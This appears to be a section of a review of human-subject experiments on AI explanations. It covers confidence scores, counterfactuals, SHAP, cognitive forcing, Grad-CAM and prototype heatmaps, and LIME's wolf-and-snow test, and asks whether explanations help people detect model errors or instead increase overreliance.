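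In the first experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the two-fact model with visible weights than in the eight-fact model with hidden ones, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

### Confidence and the form of the explanation

An AI's confidence score is much quicker to read than a feature attribution, which is a list of weights. In 2020 Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared the two in a task where people judged whether someone had a high income. Cau and Spano report that people followed the AI more often when its confidence was high, with no evidence that confidence scores made the final decisions more accurate. Feature attributions did not help either. Zhang and colleagues suggested that knowing when to doubt an AI is not enough, because the person also needs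 knowledge that the AI lacks. Someone who has only the same few facts as the model can add little when it is unsure.

Cau and Spano tested the AI's confidence and four forms of explanation together. Their 288 participants each approved or rejected eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. One group worked without an AI. Another saw the AI's decision, its confidence and its 83% accuracy on test cases. Each of the other four groups saw all of this and a different kind of explanation: similar applications, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule or three counterfactuals.

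The AI's confidence had the clearest effect. The odds that people agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times higher when its confidence was high (68% to 85%) than when it was low (9% to 43%). People also rated the high-confidence cases as easier. No form of explanation produced a statistically significant increase in accuracy at the threshold Cau and Spano had set in advance, a p-value below 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest, with a p-value of 0.015, while SHAP charts had one of 0.035. According to the abstract, counterfactuals improved accuracy, but direct comparisons between the groups showed no significant differences.

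Later analyses suggested that counterfactuals made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right, even though people rated them as less clear than SHAP charts. Explanations that showed similar applications had no measurable effect, although they looked almost the same on the screen as counterfactuals. Cau and Spano ran these analyses after their planned tests, so the results are ideas to test in another experiment.

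Participants followed the AI more readily when its confidence was high, even though it did worse on those cases. It was right on two of the four decisions it made with high confidence and three of the four it made with low confidence. Participants had no way of knowing this, because they got no feedback in the main session and the advertised accuracy of 83% was well above the 62.5% in the cases they saw. The experiment shows that people respond strongly to a confidence score. Whether they should depends on how well the score tracks accuracy in the system they are using.

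Counterfactuals usually name one exact change. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tried giving a range instead. A single-point explanation might state that the AI would value a house 50,000 euros lower if it had 92 square metres of living space, while the interval version might give 88 to 96 square metres. The researchers divided 236 people between these two forms, SHAP scores and no explanation, and had all of them work through three tasks on Dutch house prices:

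- For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction, with an explanation if their group received one, and estimated the price.
- For another 20, they estimated both the price and what the AI would predict, without help, and then learned the answers.
- For 30 more, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should set the price. In half of these trials, the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

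People who had seen intervals estimated prices more accurately in the first task than people without explanations, and they chose the AI more often in the last task. The other two forms of explanation had no significant effect, though the accuracy of people's estimates did not differ significantly between the three forms. When some facts were missing, intervals no longer affected reliance, because every group chose the AI most of the time. People who don't know, for example, how many bathrooms a house has may prefer the AI's judgement even without an explanation.

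Röber and colleagues interpret the more accurate estimates as better understanding of the model, but this is doubtful because participants could see the AI's prediction when they made them and could improve by staying closer to it. The second task tested understanding more directly, and no group predicted the AI's output better than the group without explanations. Handing decisions to the AI was mostly sensible here, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers used only one model, so the experiment does not show whether intervals would also lead people to rely on a bad one.

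### Reasons that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) is the experiment most often cited against the hope that explanations help people catch errors. It used an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the AI than alone, but explanations did not increase this gain, and made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

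The competence-cue theory predicts this, but people may also have read the reasons and found them convincing. Testing explanations with no content can help distinguish these possibilities. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended food. One group saw no explanation, another a real explanation and the third a "placebic" explanation, which had the form of a reason but conveyed no information. The placebic explanations produced levels of trust similar to those produced by the real ones.

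With only about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference. It also measured what people thought of the app, not whether they would follow it when it was wrong. The results tentatively support the competence cue, but the evidence is about as fragile as that from the copying-machine study that inspired the experiment.

In Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues' *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), 218 people read the CVs of six applicants for a job in insurance and finance, saw an algorithm's suitability score for each and gave their own score. The algorithm's score matched the average rating from six graduate students of organisational psychology for three applicants and was 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five qualities, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the algorithm's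 score, which gave them reasons they could check.

Hunsicker and colleagues drew the charts to match the scores, including the wrong ones. One chart showed English lowering the score of an applicant whose CV listed fluent English, and an above-average final grade lowering it heavily. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, although the researchers had expected them to notice such contradictions and reject the scores. The charts made participants feel that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), but did not make them more surprised by wrong scores.

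For accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference. This may be because people already agreed fairly well with those scores. Their ratings were on average 15 points away from the accurate scores and 27 points away from the wrong ones, so a general pull towards the algorithm could shift ratings further when the algorithm was wrong. That is a simpler explanation than charts being persuasive only when the AI is wrong. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers made up the charts, so the result is about how people respond to plausible-looking reasons. It doesn't show what they would gain from a real model's attributions.

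*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) investigated why explanations might mislead. With advice from an AI, 200 people decided whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars, and about half of them also saw SHAP charts. The AI had been right on 98% of test cars, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was wrong half the time. On average, participants abandoned 1.0 correct answer for wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers by taking correct advice.

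After the task, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent, and how responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues fitted a model that split the link between transparency and abandoned right answers into three parts:

total link = direct link + link through trust in competence + link through responsibility

0.173 = −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217

Overall, people who found the AI more transparent abandoned more right answers. They also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with abandoning more right answers. Among people who gave the AI the same competence rating and the same responsibility rating, those who found it more transparent abandoned fewer right answers.

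The idea is plausible, particularly the part about responsibility, since people who feel that the AI is responsible for mistakes have less reason to check. But the evidence is weak. The researchers randomised only who saw the charts, so the links between the ratings and the decisions are correlations. People who had just followed the AI on several cars may have rated it as competent to justify what they had done. The direct comparison does use the random assignment, but the correlation between seeing a chart and the number of right answers abandoned was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200.

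The 50% error rate also affected the results. Because the advice was no better than a coin toss, participants could gain from it only by telling good advice from bad. This rate gave the researchers plenty of errors to study, but a bank's staff would abandon far fewer right answers with a 98% accurate model, even if they behaved exactly like these participants.

### Making checks cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran maze experiments in response to such pessimistic results. Explanations reduced overreliance when they saved people enough effort, which contradicts the view that people follow an explained answer regardless of its quality.

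The mazes suited the argument because a path through a maze is unusually easy to check. Cau and Spano also point out that the researchers simulated both the AI and its explanations. A SHAP chart may look just as orderly for a wrongly refused loan as for a rightly refused one. The maze experiments therefore show that a good enough check can work, but not that a SHAP chart provides one.

The cost-benefit theory also suggests why explanations may look ineffective in the laboratory. Cau and Spano regarded their loan task as high-stakes because they paid a bonus for each correct decision, but the bonus was 12 pence. A participant who believed the advertised accuracy would expect the AI to be wrong on 17% of applications. Catching every error would then earn them an average of about 2 pence per application (0.17 × 12). At the study's pay rate of 9 pounds an hour, this is worth eight seconds of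 reading, in which few people could compare three counterfactuals with eleven facts about an applicant.

Participants with little at stake may not read explanations carefully. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, an online experiment with an AI that gave advice, found that many people barely read the explanations. An experiment can therefore report that an explanation had no effect when many participants never took it in. Higher stakes might lead to more careful reading, but a professional with a long queue of cases also has only seconds for each one, so the laboratory's incentives are realistic for some workplaces.

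### Making people think first

If people skip explanations, a designer can use cognitive forcing, which adds a step that is harder to skip. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 participants, who tried to lower the carbohydrates in a meal by swapping an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Others got the suggestion immediately, with an explanation or a statement of how uncertain the AI was.

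The forcing steps reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary explanations, but they made the system less pleasant to use. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that picks its interface by customer satisfaction would probably pick one that reduces overreliance less.

A two-step workflow is a form of cognitive forcing. People in the third apartment experiment caught more of the model's mistakes, probably in part because they had already looked at each apartment without a model to distract them. But according to several studies cited by Cau and Spano, better scores in such workflows may come from agreeing more with the AI, including when it is wrong, and not from thinking more critically. Explanations may also add little once people have answered on their own. In the two-step bird-naming experiment of *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation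 Style on Human-AI Reliance*, accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points with the AI's answer alone and by 4.1 to 7.3 points with the various explanations.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), a study of meal planning for diabetes, shows how strongly people can follow bad advice even after answering first. The 108 participants answered each of 20 questions alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six additions to the interface. The counts of right and wrong answers before and after the suggestion give the following rates.

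| What people did after seeing the AI's suggestion | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | 62 of 1,193 (5%) | 94 of 203 (46%) |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | 200 of 481 (42%) | 19 of 283 (7%) |

Participants abandoned nearly half of their right answers when the AI suggested a wrong one, and they also rejected much of its good advice. Overall, their accuracy rose from 64.6% alone to 67.5% with the AI, which by itself was right on 77.5% of the questions.

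The counts also support Zhang and colleagues' suspicion about knowledge. Working alone, people correctly answered 71% of the questions that the AI got right, but only 42% of those it got wrong. The AI's errors were mostly on questions that people also found hard, so in more than half of these cases people did not have the right answer themselves.

The six additions were a written explanation, an image with the AI's reasons marked on it, confidence levels, a request for people to state their own confidence and guess the AI's, questions from the AI, and a chart comparing the person's record with the AI's. Chen and colleagues count the last four as cognitive forcing, although showing someone a confidence level does very little to make them think.

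It is hard to say which of these worked. According to the abstract, confidence levels, written explanations and performance charts improved accuracy. According to the results section, confidence levels and the marked images did, but a few lines later the same section says the images had no significant effect. Only the benefit of confidence levels appears in both places. Average trust ratings fell in all six groups, but only one drop was statistically significant. The text says this was in the group with the AI's questions, while the table says it was in the group with the performance chart. Even without these contradictions, 18 people per group were too few to rank six designs reliably.

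The ratings also depended on what people were asked to rate. People who saw written explanations or marked images rated the AI as significantly more reliable afterwards, but their trust ratings fell slightly.

### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing most helped people high in need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Researchers measure it with a short questionnaire. If the finding holds generally, it is a problem for designers, because forcing steps would least help the people who accept advice without much thought.

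Later experiments have not found a consistent effect of need for cognition. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no effect of it on overreliance in hard mazes. In the loan experiment, people high and low in need for cognition did not differ in accuracy or in how difficult they found the cases, and both groups ranked the explanation as more important to their decision than the AI's prediction and confidence. Cau and Spano suggest that loan applications with eleven facts may be so demanding for beginners that enjoying thinking no longer helps. Need for cognition may also matter mainly when an interface forces people to think, which theirs did not.

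Researchers usually analyse the trait by splitting participants at the middle score, which was 3.5 out of 5 in the loan experiment. This makes a real effect harder to find, because it separates people with nearly identical scores and groups those just below the middle with people who intensely dislike thinking. Cau and Spano repeated their tests with the full range of scores and still found no effect, which makes their negative result more convincing.

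A separate reanalysis by the same pair, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It combined part of the loan data with data on job applications, for a total of 242 people, and compared explanations of the individual case with explanations of the model in general. When the AI was right, explanations of the individual case were associated with more accurate decisions. When it was wrong and had low confidence, they were associated with less overreliance among people low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy thinking) and more among people high in it. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking read the reasons closely enough for a wrong answer to convince them.

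This result would reverse the earlier finding, but it comes from only 133 decisions and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). The reported effect sizes also conflict. According to the paper's text, overreliance fell from 28% to 11% in the low group and rose from 17% to 24% in the high group. The coefficients in its table imply much higher rates for the job applications, falling from about 81% to 62% in the low group and rising from about 67% to 80% in the high group. The direction is the same in both versions, but an interface that chose explanations by personality would need much firmer evidence.

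## Experiments with heatmaps: can people tell when an image classifier is wrong?

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the usual explanation of its answer is a heatmap. Explanations should be more likely to help people catch mistakes with pictures than with tables of data, because people often have the knowledge to judge the answer themselves. Almost anyone can recognize a bus in a photograph, while few people can tell from a table whether a borrower will repay a loan. Most experiments use photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, or harder sets of bird species or dog breeds.

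### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method that recurs in most of these experiments. It works on convolutional networks, which pass a picture through layers that detect increasingly complex patterns. The last of these layers produces a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid over the picture, 14 by 14 squares in some of the original networks, and the number in each square shows how strongly one pattern appears there. To explain the class "dog", Grad-CAM goes through four steps:

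1. It calculates how much the network's score for "dog" would change if each number in each map rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients.
2. It averages the gradients over all the squares of a map, which gives that map a single weight.
3. In every square, it multiplies each map's number by the map's weight and adds up the results.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the picture and turns the totals into colours.

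As formulas, with y for the class score and A for the numbers in a map:

weight of a map = average over its squares of ∂y/∂A

heat in a square = max(0, sum over all maps of [weight × A in that square])

Suppose a photograph shows a dog above a cat, and the network has only two maps and four squares. For the dog score, the first map has a weight of +0.5 and the second has a weight of −0.4.

| Square | Map 1 (floppy ears) | Map 2 (whiskers) | Weighted total | Heat |
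|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |

The heatmap shows which parts of the image supported "dog", but not which features the network detected there. A real network has hundreds of maps without names like "floppy ears", and Grad-CAM combines them into one total per square. Its last step removes the whiskers, which counted against "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a heatmap can easily locate a cat without making clear why the network called it a "tiger cat". Someone who suspects it is another kind of cat learns little from a red patch over the animal.

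Sometimes a heatmap can expose a flaw just by showing which parts of an image a classifier relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82% to 90%.

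But a heatmap can highlight a sensible part of the image even when the answer is wrong. In another test, the researchers made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network was more than 99.99% certain that it showed an airliner. The heatmaps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals, although the network gave both classes a probability of almost zero. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as a strength of the method, but it is also a warning for anyone checking an answer, because Grad-CAM can draw a convincing heatmap for a class that the network has ruled out.

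### The first trust study and the sanity checks

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two networks. They showed 54 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers an explanation from VGG-16 and one from the less accurate AlexNet, where both networks gave the same answer about the same picture. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. On average, they favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 points with the new explanations and by 1.00 with an older method, Guided Backpropagation.

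The experiment used only pictures that both networks had labelled correctly, so that people could not tell from the answers which network was better. As a result, nobody had to spot a wrong answer. The new explanations were Guided Grad-CAM images rather than plain Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation to bring out details such as fur and stripes.

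Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM images both later failed a basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of the network should change. Grad-CAM heatmaps did change, but the other two kinds of image stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so the explanation looked sound. Its images resemble those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier.

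The 54 workers may therefore have been judging how crisp the pictures looked. They tended to choose the better network, but VGG-16 and AlexNet are built differently, which could affect the pictures regardless of what the networks had learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how far these failures generalise. Its test pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed, so whether a method fails depends partly on the task. A method that passes may still not help people spot errors, because its heatmaps can depend on the network's weights and still look equally good for right and wrong answers.

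### Can people judge an answer from its explanation?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this directly. They ran 19 small studies on Mechanical Turk, with 50 people each, to compare four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, so its heatmap shows the sum it actually computes. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, explain an answer with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs that the network treats as typical. ProtoPNet matches parts of a new bird photograph to its prototypes and adds up the similarities for each species. ProtoTree works through a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a prototype is present.

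In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names, so people had to rely on the explanation. The last column of the table gives the sensitivity d′, calculated from the average rates.

| Method and pictures | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
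| Grad-CAM, birds | 72% | 67% | 0.15 |
| BagNet, birds | 76% | 58% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73% | 54% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66% | 63% | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 71% | 55% | 0.42 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66% | 64% | 0.04 |

On average, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong answers. Their design can't establish that, because it had no group without explanations. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Some people may also answer "correct" when they are unsure. The low d′ values are better evidence of a problem, since they don't depend on that tendency.

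The distinction task removes this tendency by making people choose. They saw four possible classes for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. People averaged about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. With Grad-CAM on birds, they picked the correct class 71% of the time when the network was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong. When asked which class the *network* had chosen, people still identified it in 54% of the cases where the network was wrong, so the heatmaps were a much better guide to the network's choice than to the correct class.

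Participants nevertheless wanted explanations. After learning their scores, they said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. On average, they asked for 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 for a grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. They were therefore willing to give up the most accuracy for explanations where mistakes were most serious. The question was hypothetical, so their actual choices might differ.

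### Objections to HIVE

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50 people per study is a small number and that their tasks are far from real use. They suggest testing bird experts on bird pictures. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise more specific objections to the tests of prototypes:

- HIVE asked for finely graded ratings, which are unreliable when people understand the grades differently.
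- It marked prototypes with rectangles, which can take in part of a bird when the network in fact responded to the background.
- It sorted the prototypes by class and hid how strongly the network responded to each, so participants did not see the process they had to judge.

Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype methods and one method for finding visual concepts. People found most prototypes sensible on their own (95% for the best method), but they saw a similarity between the prototype and the matched part of the new picture at most 43% of the time. This supports HIVE's finding that ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.06).

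In a further task, participants saw a picture's ten strongest prototypes with their relative strengths and class numbers, and guessed the network's answer. They guessed correctly 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 49% for ProtoPool, a later method. The task used only pictures for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer, which with ProtoPool was true of 12% of bird pictures. People can therefore work out ProtoPNet's choice when they see the strengths and class numbers. The result does not show whether they would notice that the choice was wrong, so it does not contradict HIVE's main result.

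*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) used logic to work out what an explanation must contain to account fully for a prediction, and judged nearly all of ProtoPNet's standard explanations misleading or too optimistic. On three of the image datasets, one type of complete explanation for a wrong prediction had to list every prototype at every location. If this holds more widely, wrong predictions are the ones that a short prototype explanation can't fully account for.

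### Heatmaps, similar photographs and confidence

People who use a classifier normally see its answer, and they may know something about the subject. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this more realistic situation with 320 lay people. Participants saw a photograph, the label from a network called ResNet-34 and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Before each photograph, they also got a definition and three sample pictures of the class. One group worked with this alone, and each of the others received one addition:

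- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the parts of the picture that best support the network's answer;
- a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most prominent object and ignores the classifier entirely;
- the three nearest neighbours, meaning the training photographs of the predicted class that most resemble the new one to the network.

The network was right on a third of the photographs and wrong on another third, and the researchers had altered the rest to make it fail. The table shows people's accuracy on all the photographs and the share of wrong labels they accepted on unaltered ones.

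| Shown with the label | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs | Wrong labels accepted, ImageNet | Wrong labels accepted, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% | 39% | 58% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 41% | 61% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 40% | 68% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% | 40% | 54% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% | 37% | 67% |

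On ImageNet, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly, although one contained no information about the classifier, like the random heatmaps that improved people's judgement of hotel reviews. If a heatmap helps here, it may be mainly because it draws attention to the object. Nearest neighbours did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the heatmap with no information about the classifier. On dogs, though, people were significantly less accurate with either nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone.

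The verification theory can explain why nearest neighbours help people on ImageNet but not on dogs. In one ImageNet case, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three nearest neighbours, photographs of lorikeets with blue and orange plumage, made the mistake obvious. When the network confuses two similar breeds of dog, the three photographs show dogs almost identical to the one being classified, and a layperson takes the resemblance as confirmation. A heatmap tends to cover a large part of the dog's body without pointing to the feature that separates the breeds. On unaltered photographs, nearest neighbours raise sensitivity (d′) from 1.34 to 1.58 on ImageNet and lower it from 0.47 to 0.39 on dogs.

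Nguyen and colleagues think lay people know too little about dogs. Their own check gives this only limited support. On the dog pictures, people who said they knew the breed ranged from 0.5 points more accurate to about 2 points less accurate than people who didn't, depending on the explanation. But people may recognise a breed's name without being able to tell the breed from its closest relative.

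The dog results also depend on how often the network is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match the full collections, where most labels are right. An automatic rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence judged 81.1% of dog labels correctly. People who saw the confidence score, with or without a heatmap, did worse than the rule, but people who saw nearest neighbours reached 82.9%, probably because they accepted more labels. The network labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly with high confidence, and people accepted 97% of those labels when they saw nearest neighbours, compared with 87% when they saw only the score. Accepting more labels made them less accurate when the network was usually wrong.

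On ImageNet, reweighting made the results for heatmaps look better. Accuracy in judging labels was 80.8% for the automatic rule, 84.8% for people with the confidence score, and up to 88.8% for people with a heatmap. This gain appeared even with the heatmap that ignored the classifier.

The study also included 11 machine-learning researchers, who judged ImageNet pictures. The six who saw nearest neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. Still, the experts had no visible advantage from knowing how Grad-CAM works, since lay people scored 72.6% with it.

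### Automatic scores and ratings

Experiments with people take time, so developers usually use automatic scores to compare heatmaps. One common score, the pointing game, checks whether the hottest point lies inside a box a person has drawn around the object. Others measure how much the heatmap and the box overlap. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with people's accuracy on pictures that the network had labelled correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, and in every other case they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship either. Colin and colleagues compared scores for faithfulness with people's ability to predict a classifier's output, and also found no meaningful relationship.

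A heatmap scores well on these measures if it marks the object, which it may do whether the label is right or wrong. A model can also be right for reasons that people would not think of. In an example from *GLIMPSE* (2025), a heatmap method for models that combine vision and language, the model answered correctly from the surface and lines of a sports court, while people looked at the players. The heatmap scored badly against human attention even though the evidence was good. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found that using the location of the heat alongside the model's confidence added almost nothing to the detection of errors.

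Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared automatic scores, ratings and performance in one experiment with 166 technology graduates. Participants studied three photographs of a class with heatmaps, estimated how accurate the classifier was on that class, and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation:

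| Explanation | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME (hides parts of the picture and records the effect) | 21 points | 40% |

Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. People performed best with Grad-CAM, but Guided Backpropagation had the best automatic scores. For several of these scores, a better score went with worse estimates by participants. Almost all participants (96%) had said after the practice round that they understood how to use heatmaps to evaluate a classifier. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped.

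Papers that introduce new heatmaps have long relied on people's opinions instead. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) measured "human trust" by asking 13 people which of two heatmaps better described the object, and *SS-CAM* (2020) had 10 people choose among six. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed how they trained their networks to get cleaner heatmaps and asked 65 graduate students to rate the results. On a five-point scale, trust in the model's classification was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.14 for the ones with the smoothest heatmaps.

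On ordinary pictures, however, the networks that people trusted less were more accurate. They were right about 90% of the time on the two picture sets used for the ratings, while the networks with smooth heatmaps were right about 80% of the time. The new training does make networks much harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures, but participants could not have known this from a heatmap. They gave higher ratings to cleaner heatmaps, so a developer who followed their ratings would have chosen the network that makes about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures.

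### Newer models

The best-known experiments used old classifiers such as ResNet-34, which labels only 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Many current systems use words to answer questions about pictures. Human studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to cover newer models and explanations, but few test whether people can catch wrong answers.

*EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to existing classifiers, is an exception. Its newer prototypes did not solve the problem that HIVE had found. In a task like HIVE's agreement task, participants accepted 64% of right predictions and 55% of wrong ones on ImageNet. On birds they accepted 61% of right predictions and 71% of wrong ones, so they would have done better by reversing their answers.

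Other studies test whether a heatmap marks the intended object. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps of pictures with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on. Selvaraju and colleagues gave 43 workers much the same task a decade earlier, and the workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants named an object from the parts of a picture that a heatmap highlighted. They were then shown the correct label and chose the clearest heatmap. A heatmap can do well on these tests without helping people see that the model's answer is wrong.

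*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) provides some evidence that heatmaps help people predict the choices of CLIP, a newer model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Participants guessed which of two captions CLIP would prefer, and were right 67.6% of the time without heatmaps and 80.0% with them. The improvement is large but uncertain. Everyone did the task without heatmaps first, so practice may account for part of it. The reported p-value of 0.032 is also for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it.

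People who can't see a picture, such as blind users, also use models that describe pictures in words, but they can't use a heatmap. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) argues that these users are especially likely to rely too much on a written explanation, and proposes showing them a score for how well the explanation matches the picture.

Another approach is to show many answers at once. *IKIWISI* (2025) colours a grid according to a vision-language model's answers about a series of video frames, so that people can look for inconsistencies without knowing the right answers. All participants noticed isolated cells that differed from their neighbours, and they usually checked them against the frames. A chequered pattern almost always lowered their trust. But they took a row of uniform colour as a good sign and often did not check each cell in it. They could therefore easily have missed a mistake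 that the model repeated in every frame.

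## Experiments on predicting a model's behaviour and finding its hidden flaws

A tester deciding whether to release a classifier, unlike someone checking one of its answers, has to judge from a limited number of outputs how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. The model can get every test picture right by relying on a spurious cue, which goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. If the cue is a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays, for example, an explanation may be the tester's only warning that the model relies on it.

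### LIME and the snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that explanations can give such a warning comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who introduced LIME. It explains one output of any model without looking inside the model. With a photograph, it goes through four steps:

1. It divides the picture into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies with random patches greyed out and records the model's output for each copy.
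3. It fits a simple model to these outputs, in which each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount.
4. It shows the patches with the largest weights.

The simple model needs to be accurate only near the original picture, so the fit minimises

error = sum over copies of [closeness to the original × (model's output − simple model's output)²]

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "wolf" score of 0.90. Greying out the snow lowers the score to 0.20, greying out the animal lowers it to 0.85, and greying out the trees leaves it at 0.90. A simple model that starts at 0.15 and adds 0.70 for the snow, 0.05 for the animal and nothing for the trees reproduces all four scores, so LIME highlights the snow. But LIME can only attribute the score to patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because no particular patch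 is responsible.

"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) uses a deliberately flawed classifier to test whether LIME exposes a bad model. The classifier was trained on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right, but mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority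 whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Here the explanations helped by *lowering* trust. But nearly half of the students had already suspected the snow, probably because the two mistakes pointed to it. All the students also answered twice about the same photographs, and no comparison group looked again without explanations, so some of the 13 additional students might have noticed the snow anyway.

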